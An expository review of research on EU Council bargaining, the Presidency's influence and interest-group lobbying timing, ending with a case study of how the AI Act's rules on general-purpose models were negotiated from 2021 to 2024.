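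One explanation for small states' success is that they seek allies in the Commission or the Presidency. In *Lobbying Institutional Key Players*, Panke (2012) asks how often and how effectively governments informally lobby the Commission, the Presidency and Parliament. The DEU data do not record such lobbying, but Golub tested part of the idea and found that having a position close to the Commission's or Parliament's made no significant difference to a government's losses. Neither did its negotiators' skill, as rated by experts.

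Golub found that governments with stronger diplomatic networks had smaller losses. On his network index, which runs from about 0.5 to 3.7, each additional point was associated with 227 points less weighted loss, or about four points of distance at a salience of 60. Governments that took positions on fewer issues also had smaller losses. France and Germany still did worse than these factors would predict, but only under qualified majority voting. Under unanimity, France's disadvantage almost disappeared and connections no longer made a difference. The index measures general relationships, not contacts about a particular law, so it can't show when in a negotiation contacting another government helps most.

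### The country in the chair

Studies have found more clearly that timing matters for the Presidency. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that holding the chair gave a government more bargaining power, but only in the final stages. Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, found that outcomes were closer to the position of the government in the chair at adoption than to other governments' positions, after allowing for factors such as voting power and how extreme each government's position was.

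Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, objected that both studies compare distances across issues. In the data on the Socrates education programme proposal, the scale from 0 to 100 ran from no funding to €2.5 billion on one issue, and from the wording "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area" on another. He argued that averaging distances on these two issues is like averaging a multinational's profits across currencies without converting them.

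In his own design, he tests only whether a government did better on each issue than a bargaining model predicted, and he uses two models. In the hard-bargaining model, the government whose vote is the last one needed insists on its own ideal point. Among the nine governments of the earlier example, with no law in place, that is the government at 40. In the compromise model, the outcome is the average of all positions, weighted by salience and voting power. For honey, that would be about 73 if all governments had equal voting power. France, at 100, then counts as successful because the actual outcome of 80 is nearer to its position than 73 is, and Germany, at 20, does not.

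Warntjen applied this to 94 issues, giving 1,381 cases, each covering one government on one issue. The table gives the estimated chance that a government did better than predicted.

| Model and Commission's stance | Government not in the chair | Government in the chair at signature |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining, without Commission support | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining, with Commission support | 32.4% | 55.7% |
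| Compromise, without Commission support | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise, with Commission support | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the Council Presidency when the act was signed helped a government about as much as having the Commission's support. Holding it when the Commission introduced the proposal, or when the Council reached its first-reading agreement, did not reliably help. This is odd if the advantage comes from writing compromise texts, which the Presidency does throughout. Warntjen suspects that it comes from time pressure and from the Presidency knowing more than others about what each government would accept. He also suggests that the Presidency may influence when a decision is taken more than what it contains.

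Häge (2019) suggests in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that a Presidency can leave a file it dislikes for its successor, so the laws adopted in its six months will tend to be ones it was already happy with. Its country would then look successful without having changed the text. Britain, for example, had serious reservations about the working time directive and stalled the negotiations when it held the Presidency in 1992. In 1999 Germany delayed the formal adoption of a directive on scrapped cars, although governments had informally agreed on it under the previous Presidency, and used the time to gather a new blocking minority.

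Häge's own research on working-party meetings between 1995 and 2014 supports this. In most policy areas, between 10% and 35% of the variation over time in an area's share of meetings coincided with changes of Presidency. He accepts that this can't prove the Presidency's priorities were the cause. Studies of EU spending, however, have found that countries holding the Presidency obtain more money for themselves and more aid for their former colonies, which is hard to explain by the shelving of unwelcome files. Most case studies still find that Presidencies have little influence on the substance of a deal.

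Warntjen's choice of signature as the "final act" is also a problem. Spain chaired the Council when negotiators struck the deal on the AI Act in December 2023, but his coding would credit Belgium with the final stage because it held the chair when the Act was signed in June 2024. Only one government per issue can hold the chair at signature, so his main result rests on at most 94 cases spread over a handful of Presidencies. Treating the 16 points in the table as the value of the chair would be too strong. A safer conclusion is that the Presidency controls when a file moves, which sometimes lets it wait for a better text.

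### Success in trilogue

About half of Warntjen's cases fell under codecision, the earlier name for the ordinary legislative procedure. When he analysed those separately, the government holding the Council presidency when the act was signed still had two to three times the odds of doing better than predicted, though the estimates were less certain.

The Presidency negotiates for the Council in trilogue and tells the other governments what Parliament will accept. Warntjen notes that some scholars think it can misrepresent Parliament's position to get a text it prefers. The Commission's presence makes this harder, and other governments can check with members of Parliament directly.

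In *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, Egendal (2025) studied trilogues by interviewing and observing the politicians, diplomats and officials who negotiate in them. He thinks little is known about how the three institutions bargain there, and doubts that anyone takes official minutes. He describes the negotiators as under cross-pressures, choosing between compromising and standing their ground.

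According to Egendal, the institutions are in informal contact while each is still drawing up its mandate, and they coordinate again before the first trilogue. Much of the work happens in breaks and in private meetings between sessions, and some negotiators keep pressing for changes after the last trilogue. As an intern at Denmark's representation in Brussels, he was told that "everything important happens informally". His evidence is qualitative, so it can't show how often a late push succeeds, but it suggests that a researcher who records only the mandates and the final text will miss part of the bargaining.

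*DEU IV* could help with statistical analysis because it records what the party groups, the Commission and the Council wanted before negotiations, and what the outcomes were.

### Exaggeration, luck and missing dates

A government's recorded position may be a bargaining position. If the southern governments had really wanted the country of origin on honey jars, and asked for the region only to have something to give away, they would have got exactly what they wanted despite a recorded "loss" of 20 points. Countries that habitually overstate their demands would therefore look like poor negotiators. Golub thinks the problem is limited, because the researchers checked each position with several interviewees and later analysis found that the initial positions reflected real preferences. Bicchi and Arregui are more cautious in their review, because interviewers and interviewees both have biases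 and nobody can calculate a margin of error for an interview.

Moderate governments have the opposite advantage. A government at 50 can never end up more than 50 points from the outcome, while one at 0 can end up 100 points away. In Golub's analysis, each additional point of extremity was associated with about 55 more points of salience-weighted loss, which is almost one point of distance at a salience of 60. Much of a centrist government's apparent skill probably comes from others having taken positions on both sides of it. Warntjen's comparison with a predicted outcome removes some of this luck, but not all. He counts a government as having the Commission's support if both preferred the final outcome to the old rule, so his measure of support depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain.

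The data are weakest on timing because they usually contain only one starting position for each government and one outcome. Two studies look at what happens in between. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson 2004) uses a subset of 28 proposals for which interviewees also reported how positions shifted during the talks. *Everyone's a winner (almost)* (Cross 2013) examines governments' efforts to make their positions known during negotiations. Neither covers the months before a proposal, and Bicchi and Arregui say that all the interview-based datasets miss the agenda-setting stage, when powerful interests can keep an issue from being considered.

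### Which predictions survive

The first prediction was that a lone government wins late changes only if a text has almost no votes to spare, and that it has more influence if it acts before the proposal. The Presidency may be an exception to the first part, since the government holding it seems to gain at the end of negotiations. Unlike other governments, it controls the calendar, though in the scrapped-cars case Germany needed a blocking minority as well. For governments not holding the Presidency, the studies do not record how many votes a text had to spare. None of the studies directly tests whether acting before the proposal achieves more. Warntjen's figures on Commission support fit the idea that whoever drafts the proposal has an advantage, but Golub found no benefit from being close to the Commission.

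The second prediction, that whoever would lose more without a deal makes larger concessions, fits EU lawmaking in general less well. According to Golub, models that give the status quo an important role have predicted outcomes significantly less accurately than others. One reason may be that governments value reaching some agreement so much that "no law" is hardly a threat. Another, which Warntjen mentions, is that the Commission may propose only what it expects to pass, so the hardest cases never reach the Council. First reading also has no time limit, and most files can wait. The prediction concerned deadlines, but these data do not isolate laws with a fixed date after which an unwanted rule would apply, so it remains untested for files like the 2026 amendment.

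The claim that voting rules change what a government can gain is better supported. France's disadvantage under qualified majority nearly disappears under unanimity, which fits the theory that any government can hold out when all must agree. The DEU data do not include interest groups, so testing the third prediction, about groups that help draft a compromise, requires other evidence.

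## Studies of when interest groups act and whether acting first pays

Researchers who study lobbying by companies, trade associations and campaign groups mostly use surveys and lobbying registers. Some ask when groups start lobbying on an issue, and others ask whether those that start first get more of what they want. Economists call the benefit of starting first a first-mover advantage, as they do when a firm benefits from entering a market before its rivals.

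It is hard to tell whether starting early helps groups succeed, because groups with more resources tend to start earlier. An association with a Brussels office, ten lobbyists and old contacts in the ministry hears of a plan sooner than others and would probably do well whenever it began. If early groups win more often, the cause may be their money, staff and contacts rather than their timing.

### Moving first in the pandemic

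In March 2020, governments across Europe began making rules on Covid-19 at almost the same time, which let researchers compare when groups started lobbying. Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk (2023), in *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?*, surveyed groups that lobbied on Covid-19 policy in ten European democracies. They expected early lobbying to help mainly groups that had ample resources or were heavily affected by the new policies. Timing was an important predictor of influence, but groups that the policies hardly affected did not gain from an early start in the same way as affected groups. The advantage also varied with the number of staff a group had.

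*Viral Lobbying* (Crepaz, Junk and colleagues, 2022), a book from the same survey project, describes the questionnaire used in seven countries and at EU level. Groups gave the week, between the start of March and the end of May 2020, when they began lobbying on coronavirus policies. They also rated their own impact on political decisions from 0 to 10. The researchers sent the first survey to 5,945 organisations, and 22.7% completed it. About three quarters of those that answered the timing question had lobbied on coronavirus policy by the end of May. Of these, 19% had started in the first week of March and 22% in April or later.

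A group's rating of its own impact is weak evidence of influence. Lobbyists tend to overestimate their impact, and groups that acted early may be especially inclined to credit themselves with the result. In a second survey a year later, the researchers also asked how closely policy matched each group's preferences. The most affected groups again rated their impact about twice as high as the least affected groups did, but policy matched their preferences no more closely. The book's explanation is that lobbying by one group can benefit others. For example, travel companies that lobbied for rescue money may have raised what governments offered to retailers too. Another possibility is that the most affected groups lobbied harder and mistook their effort for influence.

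The most affected groups were also slightly less satisfied with government policy in 2020. This is consistent with the prediction that involving groups can leave them discontented, but it does not test that prediction, because these groups had suffered most from the lockdowns.

### How much of the advantage is resources

The book's estimates for 2020, given in the table, also show how closely an early start is linked to other advantages. The chance of starting in the first week of March is calculated only for groups that lobbied on the pandemic.

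| Type of group | Chance of starting in the first week of March | Self-rated impact (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the pandemic | 25% | 4.8 |
| Least affected | 7% | 2.4 |
| Five or more public affairs staff | 20% | 5.1 |
| Less than one full-time post | 12% | 2.7 |
| Businesses and their associations | 18% | 4.0 |
| NGOs and citizen groups | 10% | 3.2 |

A rough calculation shows how this could create an apparent first-mover advantage in a simple comparison of early and late groups. Suppose timing has no effect on impact, half the groups have five or more public affairs staff, and half have less than one full-time post. The first-week starters would then include five large groups for every three small ones, and would report an average impact of 4.2, against 3.8 for everyone else. The same calculation with the most and least affected groups in place of large and small ones gives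 4.3 against 3.5.

The survey covered staff numbers and how affected each group was, so researchers can adjust for both. Contacts are harder to adjust for. In later interviews with about 50 group leaders, Crepaz and colleagues found that resources helped groups maintain long-term relationships with officials. But two associations with equal staff may have very different contacts, and the one whose director can phone the minister will probably act earlier and have more success. The pandemic study therefore supports the claim that early groups considered themselves more influential, but it can't show how much a given group would have gained by starting a month sooner.

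### Do lobbyists arrive before the law or after it?

Another approach uses door-pass records, which do not depend on lobbyists' memories or opinions. Lobbyists need a pass to enter the European Parliament, which publishes the list of holders. In *Timing is everything?*, Toshkov and colleagues (2013) compared these records with the EU's legislative output from 2005 to 2011. Registrations in a policy area should rise before a burst of legislation if groups put issues on the agenda, and afterwards if they mainly react to what officials propose. The researchers found neither pattern.

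*Timing is Everything?* (Berkhout, Carroll and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study with data for 2007 to 2009, explains the method in more detail. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 of the 6,033 organisations on the register, and student coders used each organisation's website to assign it to policy areas. The researchers then counted organisations and legal acts in each area for each quarter. For each area, they tested whether adding registrations from the previous two quarters predicted legislation better than past legislation alone, and then whether past legislation helped to predict registrations. Only nine of 64 areas showed a significant link, and in one of them it ran both ways. This many tests should produce about six links by chance. In a few areas, including eggs and sugar, more registrations preceded less legislation, which could mean that opponents of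 legislation succeeded or could be noise.

The result rules out a rule that lobbyists generally come first or generally come second. A door pass shows that an organisation was present, not what it asked for or whether it got it, so the study can't show whether arriving early helps. Two quarters is also short compared with the year or so that an EU law usually takes, so the test would usually miss any lobbying before the proposal. The researchers suspect that opposite patterns cancel out. For example, rail companies might press for a new transport law, and airlines might arrive later to stop it.

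Interest groups follow the legislative calendar when everyone knows the date in advance. De Figueiredo (2024), in *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying*, examined up to 25 years of spending records from US states and found that lobbying rises substantially while legislators write the budget. Business groups account for most of the increase, but lobbying also intensifies among groups that the budget affects relatively little.

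### Following the chair

The Council Presidency also follows a published calendar, and neither a government nor its country's lobbying industry can bring the country's turn forward. So if lobbying increases in whichever country holds the Presidency, the industry's existing money and contacts can't explain the timing. Van Gruisen (2026) uses this calendar to study lobbying in *Lobbying and Rotating Leadership*, a Leiden University working paper. Governments rarely publish who lobbies them, so he looks for the effect in the earnings of firms that lobby for clients.

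He first examined economic output in the EU's capital regions from 1993 to 2021. In the year a country held the Presidency, output in its capital's finance and business services sector, which includes lobbying firms, was about 2% higher than otherwise expected. He found no statistically significant rise in five other sectors.

He attributes the 2% mainly to lobbying, which is hard to accept. The sector is worth about €20 billion in the average capital region, so 2% is about €400 million, a very large sum for extra lobbying of one government. The estimates for the two years after a Presidency, 2.6% and 2.2%, are also close to the 2.9% for the Presidency year in the same analysis, though only the 2.9% is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only just.

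Van Gruisen also compared the revenue of Dutch firms around the Netherlands' Presidency in the first half of 2016. Revenue at 625 management consultancies, the category that includes lobbying firms, grew nearly 10% more than at 508 law firms and 7% to 9% more than at accountants and advertising agencies. He regards these figures as a lower bound, because many of the consultancies do no lobbying. But two good years for management consultancy in general would produce the same result, and he has only four quarters of data from before the effect begins.

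The gap opens early in 2015, a year before the Dutch took over the Presidency. Officials draft the Presidency's provisional agendas at least nine months ahead, so clients seem to hire lobbyists while a government is deciding what to put on the agenda. Warntjen, however, found that governments benefit from the Presidency mainly at the end of negotiations, so some of these clients may be paying too early, or for a say in priorities rather than wording. Van Gruisen also cites Hollman and Murdoch's earlier finding that NGOs and lobbying consultancies join and leave the EU's lobbying register in step with the Presidency, while businesses do not.

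Of the designs discussed here, the fixed rota deals best with the problem that strong groups choose when to act. Its weakness is that Van Gruisen uses clients' spending as the outcome, and clients may spend more on the chair without changing anything.

### Private contacts before a US rule

Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, measured the success of lobbying, rather than spending on it, before officials publish a proposal. US federal agencies, which write most of the country's binding rules, usually publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and then issue the final version. After the proposal is published, many departments block private contacts about the rule or require officials to record them, but few such limits apply earlier.

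Yackee studied 19 transport rules that began with an advance notice, a document in which the agency asks questions before drafting a rule. Her team contacted a sample of the written commenters, and 133 agreed to a telephone interview. The team asked them whether they had also communicated with officials outside their written comment. Separately, coders judged whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the notice suggested, and whether the agency then moved in the direction the commenter wanted.

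Almost 40% of the commenters had been in private contact with officials, most often face to face. The estimated chance that the agency moved the way a commenter wanted was 58% without private contact and 82% with it. The effect was larger for blocking rules than for shaping them. The chance rose from 43% to 84% for the seven rules that agencies eventually withdrew, and from 64% to 82% for the twelve they completed. Yackee calls this comparison only suggestive because it divides an already small sample.

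The study compares people who only wrote with people who also talked to officials. It is often relevant to advice about lobbying early, but it does not compare early groups with late ones, because everyone in the sample had answered the advance notice. Yackee adjusted for other tactics, such as going through Congress, and for the rule's importance and complexity, but not for a group's money or staff. Officials may also prefer to talk to people whose views they already share, in which case agreement would lead to contact rather than the other way round.

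Federal and state officials were the largest group of participants who reported private contacts, at 39%, and most of them came from state transport departments. Businesses made up 31%, and campaign groups, academics, unions and others made up another 31%. Government participants also rated the effect of their contacts highest, at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for businesses. These figures are self-reported and come from one policy area, but they suggest that a lower level of government can be heard before a proposal is made, even without a formal right to be consulted.

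Early influence probably matters more in US rulemaking than in EU lawmaking. American courts often object when a final rule goes beyond the scope of the proposal, so whoever shapes the proposal also limits what the final rule can cover. In the EU, the Council and Parliament can add whole subjects to a proposal, as they did with general-purpose AI.

### Coalitions, attention and allies with votes

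Some researchers of EU lobbying think the situation around an issue explains success better than anything an individual group does, including when it starts lobbying. In *The contextual nature of lobbying* (2011), Heike Klüver compared groups' consultation submissions to the Commission with its later proposals. Success depended on the size of a group's coalition relative to the opposing one and on how much attention the issue attracted. The characteristics of individual groups made no systematic difference. This finding counts against the idea that rich groups simply buy results, as does evidence noted by Crepaz and colleagues that business is more likely than others to lose in EU policymaking.

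Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, argue that interest groups can change US rules as late as White House review, especially if the groups that lobby agree with one another.

Whether decision-makers already agree may matter as much as timing. In the bargaining example, a group can change the result by persuading the government at 40 when the proposer needs its vote, but may achieve nothing by persuading the government at 90, even a year earlier. Warntjen's finding that governments do better with the Commission's support fits this view. Van Gruisen's formal model goes further and assumes that lobbying a government is useless unless that government holds the chair or its vote decides the outcome.

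This evidence is good reason to doubt that acting early is enough to win much. It does not show that timing matters less than coalitions, because all the groups Klüver studied took part at the consultation stage, so she could not compare them with groups that started later. Timing also affects coalition-building, because a large coalition takes months to assemble. A group that begins after the Council has fixed its position may find that potential allies have already settled for something else.

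### From an emergency to a three-year law

The pandemic findings concern decisions that governments made within weeks. On 10 March 2020 only a handful of European countries had closed their schools, and by 27 March almost all had. A group that took a month to organise had missed the decision. The AI Act took three years, and a month's delay in the middle of a Council working party's discussions would have done a group little harm. So the size of any advantage in the survey is a poor guide to how much acting first helps on an ordinary law.

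Officials also had unusual reasons to listen to groups during the pandemic. According to Rasmussen, who studies lobbying, governments actively sought out their expertise. Groups knew within days how a lockdown would affect them, whereas a company or safety organisation following a law on a new technology may not know which clause matters to it until negotiators rewrite the text. It can therefore start lobbying on the law early and still be late to lobby on that clause.

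Staff numbers probably matter more over three years than over three months. Even in the first months of the pandemic, well-staffed groups lobbied about 22 times on average and poorly staffed ones 11 times. An organisation with one lobbyist could lobby as much as a larger one for a few weeks, but not through a consultation, four Council Presidencies, two parliamentary committees and a trilogue, so it would have to choose when to lobby.

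The finding that early lobbying helps mainly those with something at stake is more likely to carry over, because officials need information from affected groups in any kind of lawmaking. It should apply most directly when time is short, such as in the weeks after a serious accident, during feedback periods on draft Commission acts, or when lawmakers have to revise a law by a fixed deadline.

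## The foundation-model rules in the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Lawmakers rewrote the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models at almost every stage of the negotiation, and some of the drafts, minutes and lobbying papers are now public, so we can trace how the rules changed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in Brussels, obtained many of these documents through freedom of information requests. They are good evidence of what companies asked for, but the group's judgements about what the companies achieved need more care, because it starts from the view that companies achieve a great deal.

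### Putting the question off, 2021 and 2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal based duties on how people use an AI system, so it placed none on developers of general-purpose models. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Council minutes showing that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

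In August 2021, within months of the proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, called on lawmakers to cover systems with many purposes, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. That November, the Slovenian Presidency's first compromise text mentioned general-purpose AI, but mainly to exclude it, which was nearly the opposite of what the institute had asked for. Releasing such a system would not in itself bring a developer under the Act, and whoever adapted the system to a high-risk use would take on the duties.

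France held the Council Presidency in the first half of 2022 and proposed stricter rules, under which developers of general-purpose systems would have to check their own products against requirements lighter than those for high-risk AI. According to the minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May 2022, some governments welcomed this and others wanted such systems left out of the Act altogether. The Commission had by then changed its mind and supported including them. Cédric O, France's digital minister until that spring, told a conference in New York in 2022 that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from America's.

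Google objected to the French text, telling the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In July 2022 it wrote that some of the high-risk requirements would be difficult or impossible for general-purpose systems to meet. It wanted the company adapting a model for a risky task to be responsible for compliance. Microsoft wrote to the Czech Presidency that autumn that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI. Shortly before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI also argued that the EU should regulate applications rather than the technology itself.

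The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Its Article 4b applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, but left the Commission to decide later, in an implementing act, how to adapt the requirements to those systems. Microsoft had wanted no section on general-purpose systems, and the one the Council adopted still lacked most of its content. Schyns treats the postponement as a victory for the large technology companies. Governments may also have had their own reasons to wait, since few officials in 2022 could have said what a sensible test of a general-purpose system would look like.

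### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council position and too late to affect it. Parliament could still change its own text. Its members had debated general-purpose AI since that summer, but as late as February 2023 Schyns expected both institutions to postpone the question. By June, Parliament had written duties for developers into its version of the Act.

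The subject had been on the agenda since 2021, but ChatGPT gave many politicians who had not followed the file a reason to care about one clause in it, which neither side's lobbying had done over the previous year and a half. Researchers at Stanford University had already defined "foundation models", and Parliament largely adopted their wording. This is close to Kingdon's account of a policy window, in which a problem suddenly gains attention and specialists have already prepared a solution. The Future of Life Institute added to the attention in March 2023 with an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Nobody can cleanly separate the letter's effect from that of the product that prompted it.

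In March 2023 the rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT, which produce complex texts without human oversight, as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, replied that this would cover many activities that carried no risk at all. Lobbying peaked that month. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 277 meetings on AI that members registered between January and mid-October, 67 of them in March. Industry and trade associations took part in 185, and civil society groups in about one in ten. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that OpenAI's representatives asked her for "flexibility" and that Microsoft's representatives preferred voluntary commitments.

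By the time Parliament adopted Article 28b in June, it had dropped the rapporteurs' idea of classifying foundation models as high-risk by default. Instead, developers would have to show the authorities how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training and disclose that the content was AI-generated.

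Advocates disagreed about this text. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, said its coverage of foundation models was limited. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that talk of existential risk suited the companies because it gave them access to senior politicians and led to voluntary promises about a distant future. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, focused on the most capable models and warned that their developers were racing ahead with technology they called dangerous. The Act puts its heaviest duties on a few very capable models, which is closer to The Future Society's concern than to those of the other two groups.

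ChatGPT's release persuaded Parliament to regulate models, but it also led to some of the opposition to the rules, because it gave the French and German governments national companies to protect from regulation. The French company Mistral AI was founded in the spring of 2023, after the Council had adopted its position in December 2022, and raised €105 million within about four weeks. In April 2023 the German economy ministry advised in an internal memo that it should make itself "visible" in AI because of the media coverage.

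### The November reversal

Trilogue talks began after Parliament's vote. The largest companies sent their chief executives to Europe and had their lawyers work on the clauses. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. In September, Google asked that the rules cover only the most capable models, and only when companies deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company never places on the market. Meta, Google and Microsoft all opposed the disclosure of copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that copied the four-column format of the negotiators' working document, with Meta's suggested wording in the last column. The United States government also suggested edits, including that outside experts need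 only be "sufficiently" independent.

In October the negotiators considered dividing foundation models into tiers. Developers of "very capable" models would have needed regular vetting by independent auditors and a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into this top tier. The press reported the idea on 17 October, but Microsoft had already sent governments a revised paper on 13 October arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Google opposed the new tier a few days later. It wanted tests of finished products, like crash tests for cars, and thought the proposal amounted to inspecting the details of production.

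Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha wanted no rules on models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a language model to the programming language C in a statement that Willison, a software developer, reproduces on his blog. Mensch argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate C, even though somebody might write malware in it. Cédric O, the former minister, who was advising Mistral in these months, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the rules.

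Mistral and Aleph Alpha had unusually good access to officials for their size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral, with 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat. French senators accused Cédric O, a former minister, of a conflict of interest. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that an independent authority supervises former ministers and that the government had listened to all sides, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

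The Council's disagreement became public in early November. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, at which France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules on foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the talks two hours early. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the chance of a law at 10% at most when he left the room. Five days later he put it at about 50%.

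On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI "rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only fixed obligation would be to publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the problem, the EU could study the failures and set up a system of sanctions. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carries a Reuters report, calls the commitments voluntary but binding.

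Parliament rejected the idea. Before the paper appeared, Benifei had acknowledged that one option was to leave the subject to a future AI body and implementing acts, but said that delegating it "is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Delegating it would have meant going back to something like the Council's Article 4b. Parliament's negotiators called off a meeting on 20 November, and the Spanish Presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would continue its efforts, according to Table.Media (2023), a German news service. Amnesty International told the three governments not to undermine the Act and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, as ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress.

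Governments could intervene this late because they had never agreed a position on duties for foundation models. The Council's 2022 position dealt with general-purpose systems, and Parliament added the duties on models afterwards. The Presidency therefore needed a new mandate from Coreper before it could accept any deal, which gave each government a second chance to object. The three states needed only one more to block the text, and Table.Media thought it foreseeable that rules on models would not reach a qualified majority. The case fits the prediction that late pressure works when a text has few votes to spare.

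### The Presidency's compromise and the final deal

Spain, which held the Council presidency, put a compromise to the ambassadors on 28 November in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It described the obligations in the compromise as "very limited". Every developer of a general-purpose model would have the documentation, copyright and training-data duties now in the Act, and would also have to evaluate the model. Developers of models with systemic risk would have further duties. The draft presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and that it had significant reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Developers could show compliance through codes of practice, which the Commission would approve by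 implementing act. Fines would begin about a year after the necessary implementing acts.

The Presidency's text drew on proposals from all sides. It put the duties in the law, as Parliament wanted. Its codes resembled those in the three-state paper, and in a footnote the Presidency instructed drafters to add a recital (an explanatory paragraph) on model cards. The text dropped the external vetting considered in October, but the AI Office could still appoint independent experts to examine a model afterwards.

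Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December, and the table follows the duties from the first text to the last.

| Text | Duties on the developer of a frontier model | Who settles or checks the details |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None for the model | Nobody |
| Slovenian Presidency text, November 2021 | None for releasing a general-purpose system | Whoever adapts it to a high-risk use |
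| French Presidency text, spring 2022 | A lighter version of the high-risk requirements | The developer, through internal checks |
| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, in adapted form, if the system may serve high-risk uses | The Commission, by implementing act |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Deal with foreseeable risks; summarise copyrighted training data; disclose AI-generated content | National authorities, under duties fixed in the law |
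| Outline in trilogue, October 2023 | For "very capable" models, also external vetting and a strategy for reducing risks | Independent auditors |
| Three-state paper, 18 November 2023 | Publish a model card and follow a code of conduct | Developers; a governance body could check |
| Presidency compromise, 28 November 2023 | Evaluate and document the model; above the thresholds, also assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure the model | Codes of practice; the AI Office |
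| Deal of December 2023, as adopted | Document the model; above 10^25 operations, also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and secure it | The Code of Practice or standards; the AI Office |

Between the Presidency's compromise and the Act, the threshold fell from 10^26 operations to 10^25, so the stricter duties applied to models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe 10^25 as a reported middle ground between Parliament's demand of 10^24 and the Commission's of 10^26. The number of business users no longer triggers the presumption by itself, but the Commission considers it when designating a model.

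By contrast, the Presidency would have required every developer to evaluate its models, but the Act requires evaluation only for models with systemic risk, which helped smaller companies. In the November draft, following an approved code created a presumption of compliance, but in the Act it does not. The Presidency also intended to insist that the Commission update the threshold by implementing act, to keep governments more involved, but the Act uses a delegated act. The note warned the ambassadors that the Presidency would need to make some concessions of this kind.

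Both sides were under deadline pressure. Without a deal in December, the Act might not have passed before the European elections of June 2024, and Tudorache called 6 December "the last date". Parliament's negotiators would have lost most of two and a half years' work. France, Germany and Italy also said they wanted an AI Act, so having no deal was not obviously attractive to them either. Tudorache described three linked disputes, over foundation models, police use of biometric identification and the division of enforcement between the EU and national authorities, and thought negotiators had to solve them together. Negotiators may therefore have traded a concession on models for one on policing, which a comparison of the model clauses alone would not show.

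### What the three governments got

The next table sets the requests in the three-state paper beside the Act.

| What the three governments asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Rules on applications of AI and none on the technology as such | Duties on models, whatever their use |
| No division of foundation models into two tiers | Two tiers, with a presumption at 10^25 operations |
| Codes of conduct in place of "un-tested norms" | Legal duties, with a Code of Practice as one way to show compliance |
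| Model cards listing parameters, intended use, limits and test results | Technical documentation that covers much of the same ground |
| A governance body that writes guidelines and checks model cards | The AI Office, which can also demand access to a model and order it off the market |
| No sanctions at first, and later only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, from one year after the duties began |
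| A way for companies to report breaches by model developers | A right for companies that build on a model to complain |
| A distinction between models and general-purpose AI systems | The same distinction |
| European standards in support of the rules | Harmonised standards as another way to show compliance |

France, Germany and Italy failed to keep the Act from regulating models, which it does in two tiers, with fines. They did better on the means of compliance, where their proposals for codes, documentation and a delay before sanctions all have some counterpart in the law. It is uncertain how much credit they deserve for this, because Parliament's Article 28b already contained documentation duties, and the distinction between models and systems follows from combining that article with the Council's.

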